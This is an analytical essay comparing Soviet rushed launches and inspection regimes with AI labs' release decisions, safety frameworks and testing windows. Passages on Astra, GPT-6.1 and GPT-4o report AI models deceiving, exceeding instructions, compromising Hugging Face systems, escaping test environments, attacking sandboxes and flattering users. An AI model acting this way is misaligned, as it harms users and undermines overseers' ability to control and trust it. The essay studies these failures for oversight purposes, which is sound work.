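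On 24 October the commission's members gathered at a viewing terrace 800 metres from the pad. Witnesses said Nedelin took at least two calls from the Kremlin that day, possibly from Khrushchev, asking when the R-16 would fly. When the members heard of another half-hour delay, Nedelin had himself driven to the missile to find out why, and sat on a chair within 20 metres of it. His closest associates later described this as dedication, while other veterans said he had distracted the crew and made the pad more dangerous.

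Technicians were by now running several tests and preparations at once. After a series of tests, they had left one switch in its post-launch position. This switch turned on the missile's systems in a set order during flight. Someone in the command bunker reportedly asked whether to move it back to zero, and someone else said to go ahead. But the crew had already turned on the missile's batteries and burst the second stage's membranes, so only a valve kept the propellants out of the engine, and the switch opened that valve on its way back to zero.

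The second-stage engine fired at 18:45, about half an hour before the planned launch, into the full tank of the stage beneath it. Around 250 people were still near the missile. The official count was 92 dead, including Nedelin and two people whose bodies searchers found later.

The investigators blamed the control system's design, which allowed the valve to open during launch preparations, and managers who had been too confident in the missile. None of the earlier tests had revealed the design fault, so a few more weeks of the same tests might not have either. But the investigators found that the crew could have avoided the fire by resetting the switch before turning on the batteries. Without a two-day limit, the crew would have had a better chance of doing these steps in the right order, and with fewer people standing beside the missile. The investigators still recommended repairing the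 pad within 10 to 15 days so that tests could resume in November.

### Why the commission could not refuse

The commission had the formal power to postpone the launch, but its chairman wanted to launch on schedule, and several members answered to him in their regular jobs. The designers on the commission could hardly judge the missile impartially. Boris Konoplev, for example, was responsible for the control system that had caused much of the trouble, and he died on the pad while supervising checks of that system.

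The people who wanted a delay didn't raise it with the commission. Minutes before the explosion, General Mrykin, one of those who later objected to Soyuz 1, invited Yangel to step away for a cigarette. Two engineers who weren't on the commission went with them, and stepping away saved all four men's lives. According to Chertok, the engineers hoped to persuade Yangel privately to postpone that day's launch again.

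By then, refusing also meant a much greater loss. In September, Yangel could have kept the missile at the factory and caused only a delay. On 3 October, when the commission set the launch date, it could have asked for more tests, with about the same delay. After fuelling, a refusal meant giving up the missile and probably missing the anniversary, unless a second missile was nearly ready. The holiday was still two weeks away when the R-16 exploded, but the crew was hurrying because the burst membranes had left it much less time than Nedelin's deadline.

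The managers could still delay the launch by half an hour or a night, because they only had to fix the next fault. But draining the missile would have required Nedelin to tell Khrushchev that there would be no launch.

### Inspectors who could refuse

Elsewhere in Soviet industry, some inspectors had the power to reject goods, and they used it when their own superiors were not in a hurry for the goods.

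By law, a factory could deliver only what its own inspection department had approved. Markevich and Harrison quote the head of one such department at an arms factory after the war. When he labelled goods substandard, the director told him to accept them. He wrote that the director and chief engineer settled "99 per cent of disputes on the side of production". Another chief inspector tried to cable a complaint to the ministry, but his director stopped it. In 1934 the managers of an aircraft factory received an administrative penalty for poor work and, three days later, bonuses for fulfilling the previous year's plan.

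The military agents, who rejected so much output after the war, had an advantage over these inspectors because they worked for the buyer, the army. A factory director could obstruct them but couldn't sack them. In 1927 two army leaders asked for more power over the arms industry, including a say in its plans and appointments. Stalin refused, partly because he preferred to keep soldiers and industrialists at odds. His refusal may have helped the agents, since an army that ran the factories would have had its own output targets to meet.

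The armed forces were the customer for the R-16, and their representative on the commission was the man who wanted the early date, so there was no cautious buyer to hold back a hurried seller. Military agents' standards had similarly slipped during the war, when the army needed tanks at once.

In January 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government introduced state acceptance, which brought outside inspectors into civilian industry. The CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987) describes the first seven months, drawing mainly on the Soviet press. The new system covered about 1,500 enterprises, only 3 per cent of Soviet industrial facilities, but by Soviet figures they made a fifth of all industrial output and 60 per cent of civilian machinery. When inspectors rejected goods, workers and managers could lose their bonuses.

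Industrial production fell immediately, to below year-earlier levels in January and February, and grew only 0.6 per cent over the whole first quarter. Severe weather and transport problems explain part of the drop. But rejected goods awaiting repair averaged 10 to 20 per cent of production in those two months, which suggests the inspectors were doing their job.

Some factories improved. At one, the technical documents for certain products had gone untouched for ten years, "literally buried in dust". Workers began to consult such documents, and several plants that had no measuring instruments made their own. A machine-tool plant near Moscow paid bonuses according to whether goods passed inspection on the first, second or third try.

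In the second quarter, growth recovered to 2.4 per cent and rejections fell by a fifth. Either better goods or weaker inspection could explain the fall in rejections. The CIA's analysts found signs of both and suspected a "de facto compromise on quality". Inspectors granted "temporary" exemptions for old equipment and poor materials, and some inspectors faced threats or took bribes. The analysts could not tell whether the government had quietly relaxed the system or its opponents had weakened it.

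Gorbachev gave inspectors real power to reject goods but left the plan targets in place. Before the reform, according to a Soviet journalist quoted by the CIA, a manager could lose his job for missing the plan but would at worst be reprimanded for poor quality. State acceptance increased the penalty for poor quality without reducing the penalty for missing the target, so managers had good reason to try to sway the inspectors. Many still had to use bad materials from suppliers outside the system. Storming also continued. Soviet accounts attributed April's slow output partly to a rest after the rush at the end of March.

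### Who decides under the safety frameworks

If an AI company lets its safety staff reject a model but doesn't change its launch schedule, those staff might face similar pressure. OpenAI's safety staff don't have that power even on paper. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions.

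If a model reaches "Critical", the level for the most dangerous models, in any tracked area, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet that level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human guidance. The rule applies to development, so it doesn't depend on a launch date.

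Accounts differ on the power of the board committee, which Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter leads. The framework calls the committee's role oversight, which might mean only reviewing decisions after management has made them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), reports that the committee has the final say on releasing new models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign monitoring OpenAI's restructuring into a more conventional company, writes that safety and security is the one narrow area where OpenAI's non-profit parent kept total control. State attorneys general obtained commitments from OpenAI about safety and security decisions, so officials outside the company might be able to hold the board to them.

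In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on keeping AI under human control, joined the committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders could verify. Soviet commissions seldom had a member who would publish such an opinion. Having published it may make Christiano more willing to object, but it doesn't show whether management would have to listen.

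The April 2025 clause gives management more discretion by letting OpenAI adjust its requirements after a rival's release. OpenAI promised to check the risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective, but it decides for itself whether it has met these conditions.

Critics quickly attacked the clause. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, concluded that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Other specialists praised the company for publishing the framework, since no law strictly required it to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update, but objected that the company was "quietly reducing" its commitments on fine-tuned models.

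The clause can be defended on safety grounds, because withholding a model may protect very few people if a rival has already made a similar dangerous ability freely available. But the argument is open to abuse, because a company that wants to launch will easily believe that its rival has already done the damage. The promise to announce any adjustment is the most useful condition because it is the only one outsiders can check. OpenAI did not rely on the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra, the model it delayed.

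Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it updated its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the update rolled back a commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued in the update that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

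This could be true if the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that overtake it, but every company can believe that about itself. The length of the pause and the size of the company's lead also matter, because a two-week pause will rarely change who leads. Anthropic's position is at least consistent with its call that June for a global pause, which would bind its rivals too. But a promise to stop only if everyone else stops gives Anthropic's own safety staff very little to invoke on the day of a launch.

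### The Astra delay and the shelved successor

OpenAI's rule on Critical models had its first real trial in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

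On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

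According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and its framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level. The dates suggest that this commitment may not have prompted the pause. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, as OpenAI's wording implies, the pause began by 4 August, but OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until the night of 6 August. OpenAI also said the pause came after its models' attack on Hugging Face in July, though it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that attack.

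OpenAI continued some training and evaluation of Astra under the stricter controls, and restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. By its own account, then, OpenAI never had a model that it had confirmed as Critical and still considered too dangerous to release.

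OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards was fairly detailed. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding computer system instead of solving its task, Sol tried 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the first, limited release came on 3 September, 27 days after the warning.

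On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a follow-up model due in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, cites Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI had been releasing models at "breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation.

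### Whose refusal it was

The Astra and GPT-6.1 decisions suggest that AI companies can move a launch date despite competition. OpenAI gave up an October launch because of test results, although there had been no accident involving GPT-6.1. Yangel and Nedelin did nothing comparable when their tests went badly.

The delays are weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI can refuse the leadership, because the same leaders approve the release dates, the safety rules and the exceptions to those rules. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, so it was revising the rule on Critical models in the same weeks that it first applied that rule. Its public statements about the delays don't mention any disagreement between the safety staff and the leaders, but there may have been one.

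OpenAI's leaders also had their own reasons to slow down. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had an embarrassing security failure. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the shorter tests in 2025. If Freedman is right, staff can pressure the leadership by leaving, a power that Soviet engineers in secret programmes mostly lacked, although those who resign lose their say in later decisions.

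Shelving GPT-6.1 was probably a smaller loss for OpenAI than scrapping the R-16 would have been for Yangel. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, while Yangel had no earlier R-16 to offer. Shelving a model would be harder for a company with no recent model to fall back on and a rival's launch a few days away.

Anthropic faced similar questions that August but said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Its safeguards may have been better, but outsiders couldn't independently confirm that either company had made the right choice.

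Showing that safety staff can refuse would require a documented case in which they said no, the leaders wanted to launch, and the launch did not happen. In the documented disagreement over Google's Bard launch, the reviewers lost. Soviet leaders also postponed launches when they chose to, as they did with Sputnik and with Soyuz after its failed test flights, but those delays did not help Gerchik in 1960 or Prudnikov in 1967.

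In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, called the GPT-6.1 decision "great news" but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had reached the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said the published information did not show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm.

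On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI published guidelines that would give individuals more power to stop a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that every major reinforcement learning run should require a structured safety document before it continues. Under the guidelines, as 卜 describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, a member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. A group of senior people, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then reviews the document, and any one of them can veto the run.

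Giving each reviewer a veto can make a dangerous run much more likely to be stopped. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of objecting. They would stop the run about 22 per cent of the time by majority vote, but about 66 per cent of the time if one objection were enough. On Soyuz 1, where majorities overruled the dissenters, a single veto would have postponed the flight.

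The calculation depends on the reviewers deciding independently. If all three want the model finished before a rival's, or if they all owe their jobs to the same chief executive, they may stay silent together, and the veto adds very little. A single veto on the R-16 commission would have been worthless to an officer who was afraid of Nedelin. A single veto could also stop some safe runs. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The veto also applies to training runs, so a finished model might still be released over one reviewer's objection.

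OpenAI has also moved one check earlier, when refusing is easier because nobody has announced a release date or invited guests to a launch party. OpenAI says that a model like Astra must now pass an alignment test before the company's own staff may use it. Yangel could have done something similar in September 1960 by keeping a doubtful missile at the factory.

### Rules that would take the choice away

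A government could take the launch decision away from the company. In August 2026 the Trump administration briefed selected companies on a plan for reviewing AI models before their release. Axios reported that the companies still didn't know how long a review would take, who would have access to the models, or what the government hoped to learn. Participation was voluntary, and the government had not published the details. A government reviewer who can only ask for a delay has about as much power to stop a launch as an outside evaluator such as METR, though a company may find the White House harder to ignore.

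Compulsory review would create a real power to refuse a release, but it would matter who held that power. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. A government that wants a model for its own security might press for an early release, as Nedelin did with a missile he was supposed to judge. It might also hold a model back for political reasons unrelated to safety. An agency with its own staff and no interest in using the models would be less exposed to both problems.

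In its document, OpenAI proposes a starting point for safety standards shared by all developers. Such standards would weaken the excuse that being careful only lets a careless competitor win. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that governments, not AI companies, should lead the regulation. Barez also warned about companies capturing it for their own benefit. For instance, large developers could favour tests that they have already automated and that smaller competitors can't afford.

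The European Union's code of practice calls 20 business days, or four weeks, an appropriate period for testing, and evaluators can cite that figure when a company offers them three days. But the period is not a strict minimum, so a company can argue that a particular model needs less. Some outside evaluators are known to have had less time, but that alone doesn't prove a breach, because the company's own testers may have had longer.

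Lawmakers could turn the European figure into a fixed minimum. The main argument for doing so is that a late model would then delay the launch instead of shortening the tests. At present, testers have only the time between receiving the final model and the planned launch date, so they lose a day for every day the developers overrun. With a minimum, the company could not launch until the required number of days after testers received the final model. If the testers of GPT-4o received it about a week before its launch on 13 May 2024, a minimum of 20 business days would have moved the launch to early June, long after Google's conference.

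Companies would still race, but they would have to save time in development rather than testing. A company that gave its testers the full period would no longer lose ground to one that gave them a week, provided the law covered both.

There are several objections:

- Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that what matters is giving developers "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety bar, and that this isn't a fixed delay. Four weeks might be far too long for a small update and far too short for a model with new abilities.
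- A minimum can become the normal period. A company that tested for exactly 20 days could present that as proof of care, even if its testers had asked for 40.
- Companies often release updates to repair faults, and a waiting period would leave the faulty version in use for longer. The law would need an exception for repairs, and then somebody would have to decide what counts as one.
- Developers in countries without the rule could launch sooner, which is the situation that Anthropic described when it gave up its commitment to pause.
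- A waiting period before public release does nothing about the use of a model inside the company, where some of the worst risks may begin.

A company could also get round the rule by handing over an early version to start the clock and changing it later, much as Soviet managers reported machines as finished when they were not. Preventing this would require restarting the clock after any significant change and letting an outsider see what had changed.

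Most of these problems look manageable, since lawmakers could set different periods for different kinds of release and also require tests before internal use. But a minimum period would only guarantee testers time to look for faults, not that anyone would act on what they found. The R-16's engineers had about four weeks with the missile at the range and found many faults. Nedelin knew about the leak and the burst membranes but still sat down beside the missile.

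## What happens when the tests miss a fault

If testers miss a fault in a spacecraft, it may kill someone before anyone can fix it, as the parachute failure on Soyuz 1 killed Komarov. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace it overnight. This is probably the best reason to think short test windows matter less for AI, but it can also become an excuse. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who said that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into safety afterwards. With generative AI, she said, companies put the product out and plan on "fixing the issues with it later".

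The best evidence on whether they can do so is OpenAI's account of a failure. The Soviet evidence comes mainly from a Chernobyl investigation that became public about five years after the accident.

### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. The update flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. The account omits how many testers had doubts and how many people used the update, but most of what it includes counts against the company.

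OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff had also talked to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users and the model's answers to questions about subjects like suicide or health. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

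None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and good test scores. It launched the model because users in the A/B test liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

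OpenAI thinks the fault came from a combination of changes that had each looked good alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test also counted these clicks, so it could hardly have shown that the model had become too agreeable, and running it for another month might only have strengthened the case for launching.

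The update weakens one argument for short testing windows. Earlier that month, OpenAI had defended faster testing partly by saying that many releases were modest improvements. It expected this update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance, but afterwards concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The update isn't evidence that short windows cause faults, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a deadline or a rival hurried it.

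OpenAI corrected the fault quickly. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update had lasted roughly five days.

OpenAI also said it would start treating problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. It was adding tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to list known limitations even for small updates. The first change is the most important because the testers who had sensed the problem could previously only express a doubt, though OpenAI still decides how much their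 doubts count.

This supports the claim that software is different. OpenAI could replace the new version with the old one because it had the old one ready and controlled the computers running every copy of the new one. Engineers could not have replaced Komarov's parachute container with an earlier version during his descent.

### What a rollback can't undo

Tuesday's rollback didn't help users who had already followed bad advice on Saturday. OpenAI acknowledged that behaviour like this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Its account doesn't mention anyone harmed by the update. Courts will have to decide in several lawsuits whether ChatGPT harmed particular users at other times.

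Because so many people use these systems, a few days matter more than they would for most products. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. Testers who read 10,000 conversations have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. After release, if people hold 100 million conversations a day, it appears about 100 times a day. This supports the case for learning from real use, because the public will run into a rare fault long before any test team does. But somebody also has to recognise it. If only one affected user in a thousand reports the problem, the first report arrives after about ten days on average, when the fault has already affected some 1,000 people, and the company might well dismiss a single complaint.

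OpenAI noticed the sycophancy quickly because it was crude. A milder version could have lasted much longer, and users might have given it more thumbs-up ratings. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the version it restored may have had a milder form of the same fault.

Some faults produce no complaints. A person who gets help with a weapon from a model that should have refused has what he wanted and no reason to report it. The developer may detect the misuse by monitoring conversations, but it can't rely on complaints from users, as it could with GPT-4o. Companies wrote their safety frameworks for these faults. Quick correction therefore works best for faults that are obvious and fairly mild, and a developer's good record with those is weak evidence of how it would handle the worst ones.

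### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because it had never given anyone a copy. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone can then download the model and use it on their own computers.

In July 2025 OpenAI was about to publish such a model when Sam Altman postponed it. He wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that it did not know how long this would take. "Once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", he said, as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI published the model in early August, less than a month later.

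The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Most users probably would if the new version were better, but someone who wanted the old model because of its fault would keep it. Users can also fine-tune a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, so the fine-tuning tests that OpenAI's critics found missing in 2025 matter more for an open model than for one on the company's servers.

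Faults in published model weights are harder to correct than faults in Soviet hardware, because the developer can't change copies that other people have downloaded. After Soyuz 1, engineers could change the parachute container on every later ship because the Soviet programme owned them all.

Altman's delay also suggests that a developer tests more carefully when it knows it can't correct a mistake after release. If so, developers may hurry other models partly because they believe they can correct mistakes later. One postponement is weak evidence for this, and safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. Aidan Clark, who led the project, said OpenAI wanted a model it could be proud of "along every axis", which presumably included performance.

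### Danger before a release date exists

During an internal test in July 2026, AI models compromised systems at Hugging Face. One was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). The incident supports Hobbhahn's warning that a model can do harm before it is released.

OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it, the same kind of correction as withdrawing GPT-4o, but this could not undo the intrusion.

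The incident also suggests that more testing isn't always safer. To find out how much damage a model could do, OpenAI had deliberately reduced its tendency to refuse dangerous requests and left out the safeguards that protect the public version. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that Anthropic and Meta had also seen models escape from test environments, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber tests. An extra month of such tests gives testers more time to find a fault but also gives the model more opportunities to do harm, so it makes people safer only if the developer can contain the model.

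OpenAI said it was tightening its controls, even though this would slow its research. A company in a hurry could be tempted to save time on such controls as well as on tests.

### The test that Chernobyl 4 had not passed

The Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 also happened during a safety test. If the power station lost its outside electricity supply, the emergency diesel generators would take more than 60 seconds to reach full speed, according to *Chernobyl* (Macleod, 2016), an article for chemical engineers. Until then, the pumps that cooled the reactor would need another source of power. The designers wanted to use the turbine, which would keep spinning for a while after the steam stopped and could generate some electricity as it slowed. The test of this arrangement is called the turbine rundown test.

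Engineers tested Chernobyl's third reactor in 1982 and found that the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough. The fourth reactor went into service in December 1983 without passing the test. In a report reprinted in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a Soviet commission later wrote that such tests should have been part of the checks before operation. Engineers tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. In the 1985 test the voltage fell too quickly, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The fourth reactor had been running for more than two years when it exploded during another attempt.

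Macleod writes that the reactor started up before the end of 1983 to meet a deadline for energy production, and that the builders bypassed some of the tests. WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, cites the verdict in the 1987 trial over the accident. According to the verdict, the station's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, signed a document on 31 December 1983 declaring that all the tests had succeeded. If he had refused, thousands of employees could have lost bonuses worth up to three months' pay.

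The deadline is a good explanation for why Bryukhanov signed, but it can't fully explain why the test was missing. Chornobyl NPP (2015), the power station's own account, states that the other reactors of this type also went into service without it, including those that started up in other months. The Soviet commission did not blame a deadline. Designers and officials seem to have thought the test could wait, and the end of the year gave Bryukhanov a strong reason to agree.

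A deadline can therefore shorten a test or postpone it until after launch. At Chernobyl, the delay probably made the test more dangerous. In a reactor of this type with fresh fuel, extra steam in the core slowed the nuclear reaction. As the fuel aged and operators removed the absorbers installed with it, extra steam began to speed the reaction up. In late 1983 the engineers would have tested a fairly stable reactor, but by April 1986 it was much easier to push out of control.

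However, the missing test was not the fault that destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers could not establish what started the final power surge, but they thought the control rods had probably played a decisive part. The rods were supposed to stop the reaction, but because of their graphite sections, fully withdrawn rods could briefly increase it in the lower part of the core as they went back in.

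Soviet engineers had already found this effect in 1983, in tests at the Ignalina power station in Lithuania, when the reactor was stable and the effect did no damage. The chief designer told the other power stations about it and promised to change the design, but he did not, and the limits he had proposed on withdrawing the rods never came into force. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

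After the accident, the authorities announced the main corrections in less than six weeks, including more absorbers in the core and a rule that kept most rods partly inserted. Some of this work took years, but it shows that engineers could have made the reactors safer while they were in service, much as developers can update software after release. The Soviet authorities had more than two years before the accident to correct a fault that tests had already revealed, but they left it alone because it had not yet hurt anyone. An AI company could ignore a warning from its testers for the same reason, even if the model were easy to change, especially if users had not complained.

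### Late reports and late tests

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card, which Google calls a model card. It had promised the American government in 2023 that it would publish safety reports for its most powerful models, and made similar promises at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming". It published a six-page report on 16 April. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a separate report on dangerous abilities, and a longer report appeared in late June.

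If Google's statement is true, the company ran its own tests on time and was late only in publishing. A company can test a model thoroughly and be slow to write up the results, so it doesn't quite follow that companies which can't keep such basic promises are "clearly releasing models too quickly", as Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued. The failure at Chernobyl was much worse, because the document was completed on time without the test having been done.

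Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Britain's AI Security Institute only after the release. It had also used other outside testers, including Apollo Research. The institute's tests could still have led Google to correct the model, but they could not have kept a fault from reaching the public.

Google said the card was missing because the release was "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google had used a similar label for Bard two years earlier. Yet anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free from the first day. Soviet managers declared unfinished plants complete to meet a deadline, whereas Google called a widely available model unfinished, which postponed the date its public report was due.

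In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. They asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to disclose the names of its outside testers and the dates of their tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The test dates would be the most useful part, because readers could then tell whether the report or the testing was late.

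OpenAI also released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card, and said it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Google was more careful in May 2025 with Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons for longer. It announced in *Gemini 2.5* that it was taking extra time for safety tests and expert advice.

A late report does harm only if the tests were poor, because outsiders then can't point out a missing test while the model is new and easy to withdraw. Anyone with doubts about Gemini 2.5 Pro had to wait 22 days for the first six pages of its report, more than four times as long as the flattering version of GPT-4o was in use.

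## Who bears the blame and how soon outsiders learn

A hurried launch that goes wrong can injure people, end careers, lead to trials or lawsuits, cost an organisation money, or damage its reputation. Managers who expect to suffer any of these consequences themselves have a reason to give testers more time. The best evidence on who suffered them in the Soviet Union comes from Harrison's study of court and party files. For AI companies, the best evidence comes largely from lawsuits, and no court seems to have ruled yet on the plaintiffs' allegations about testing.

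### Injury

Marshal Nedelin, who set the launch date for the R-16, died beside the missile, as did the designer of its control system. Few people in charge of a hurried launch have shared the danger so fully, but sharing it doesn't seem to have made Nedelin cautious.

Most of the dead had far less say. RussianSpaceWeb reproduces the official list of the 74 people who died at the pad. Of the 57 from the armed forces, 40 ranked below captain. One officer worked on a different missile and had come only to get Nedelin to sign some paperwork. Secrecy then made things worse for the survivors. Officials refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned them until the doctors had asked several times.

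The executives who choose an AI model's launch date face no special risk from the model. The alleged victims are users and people close to them. In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and that August his family sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. Another suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). If ChatGPT played a part, as the plaintiffs allege, the mother was a third party of the kind Weil described, and she could not have protected herself by switching to another chatbot.

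### Loss of post

Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev, the future Soviet leader, to investigate the R-16 explosion. Brezhnev told the staff at the launch range that his commission did not intend to punish anybody. "All guilty had been punished already," he reportedly said. Nedelin had died in the explosion, but Yangel was hardly punished, since he kept his design bureau.

This leniency had some merit, because people who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to hide what they know. The commission also reached a detailed technical explanation. But the leniency suited the leadership too, since it still wanted the missile.

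Two men lost their posts after Soyuz 1. Fyodor Tkachev, the parachute's chief designer, lost his in 1968, after two more parachute failures in tests. The other was Pavel Tsybin, a deputy to Mishin who was responsible for ground testing of all the bureau's spacecraft but had not been directly involved in preparing Soyuz 1. In The Space Review, Siddiqi assigns part of the blame to four higher-ranking men: Ustinov, Smirnov, Mishin and the minister in charge of the space industry, Sergei Afanasyev. None of them lost his post over the accident. Mishin ran the bureau until 1974, and Ustinov, who had led the investigation, became defence minister in 1976.

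Siddiqi also thinks that some people's worries about their jobs did a lot to suppress the unofficial explanation, which blamed Mishin's own factory.

In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced Bryukhanov, the director of the Chernobyl power station, and two of his senior engineers to ten years in a labour camp, and three other men to shorter terms. None of the reactor's designers stood trial, although they had known about the fault in the control rods since 1983.

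No AI executive seems to have lost a job for cutting test time. The nearest case was in November 2023, before GPT-4o, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that he had misled the board, including about safety. Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board and the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, although the Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* states that all of them were forced out. Anyone at OpenAI thinking of confronting Altman over a launch date the following spring would have remembered this outcome.

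### What false reports cost Soviet managers

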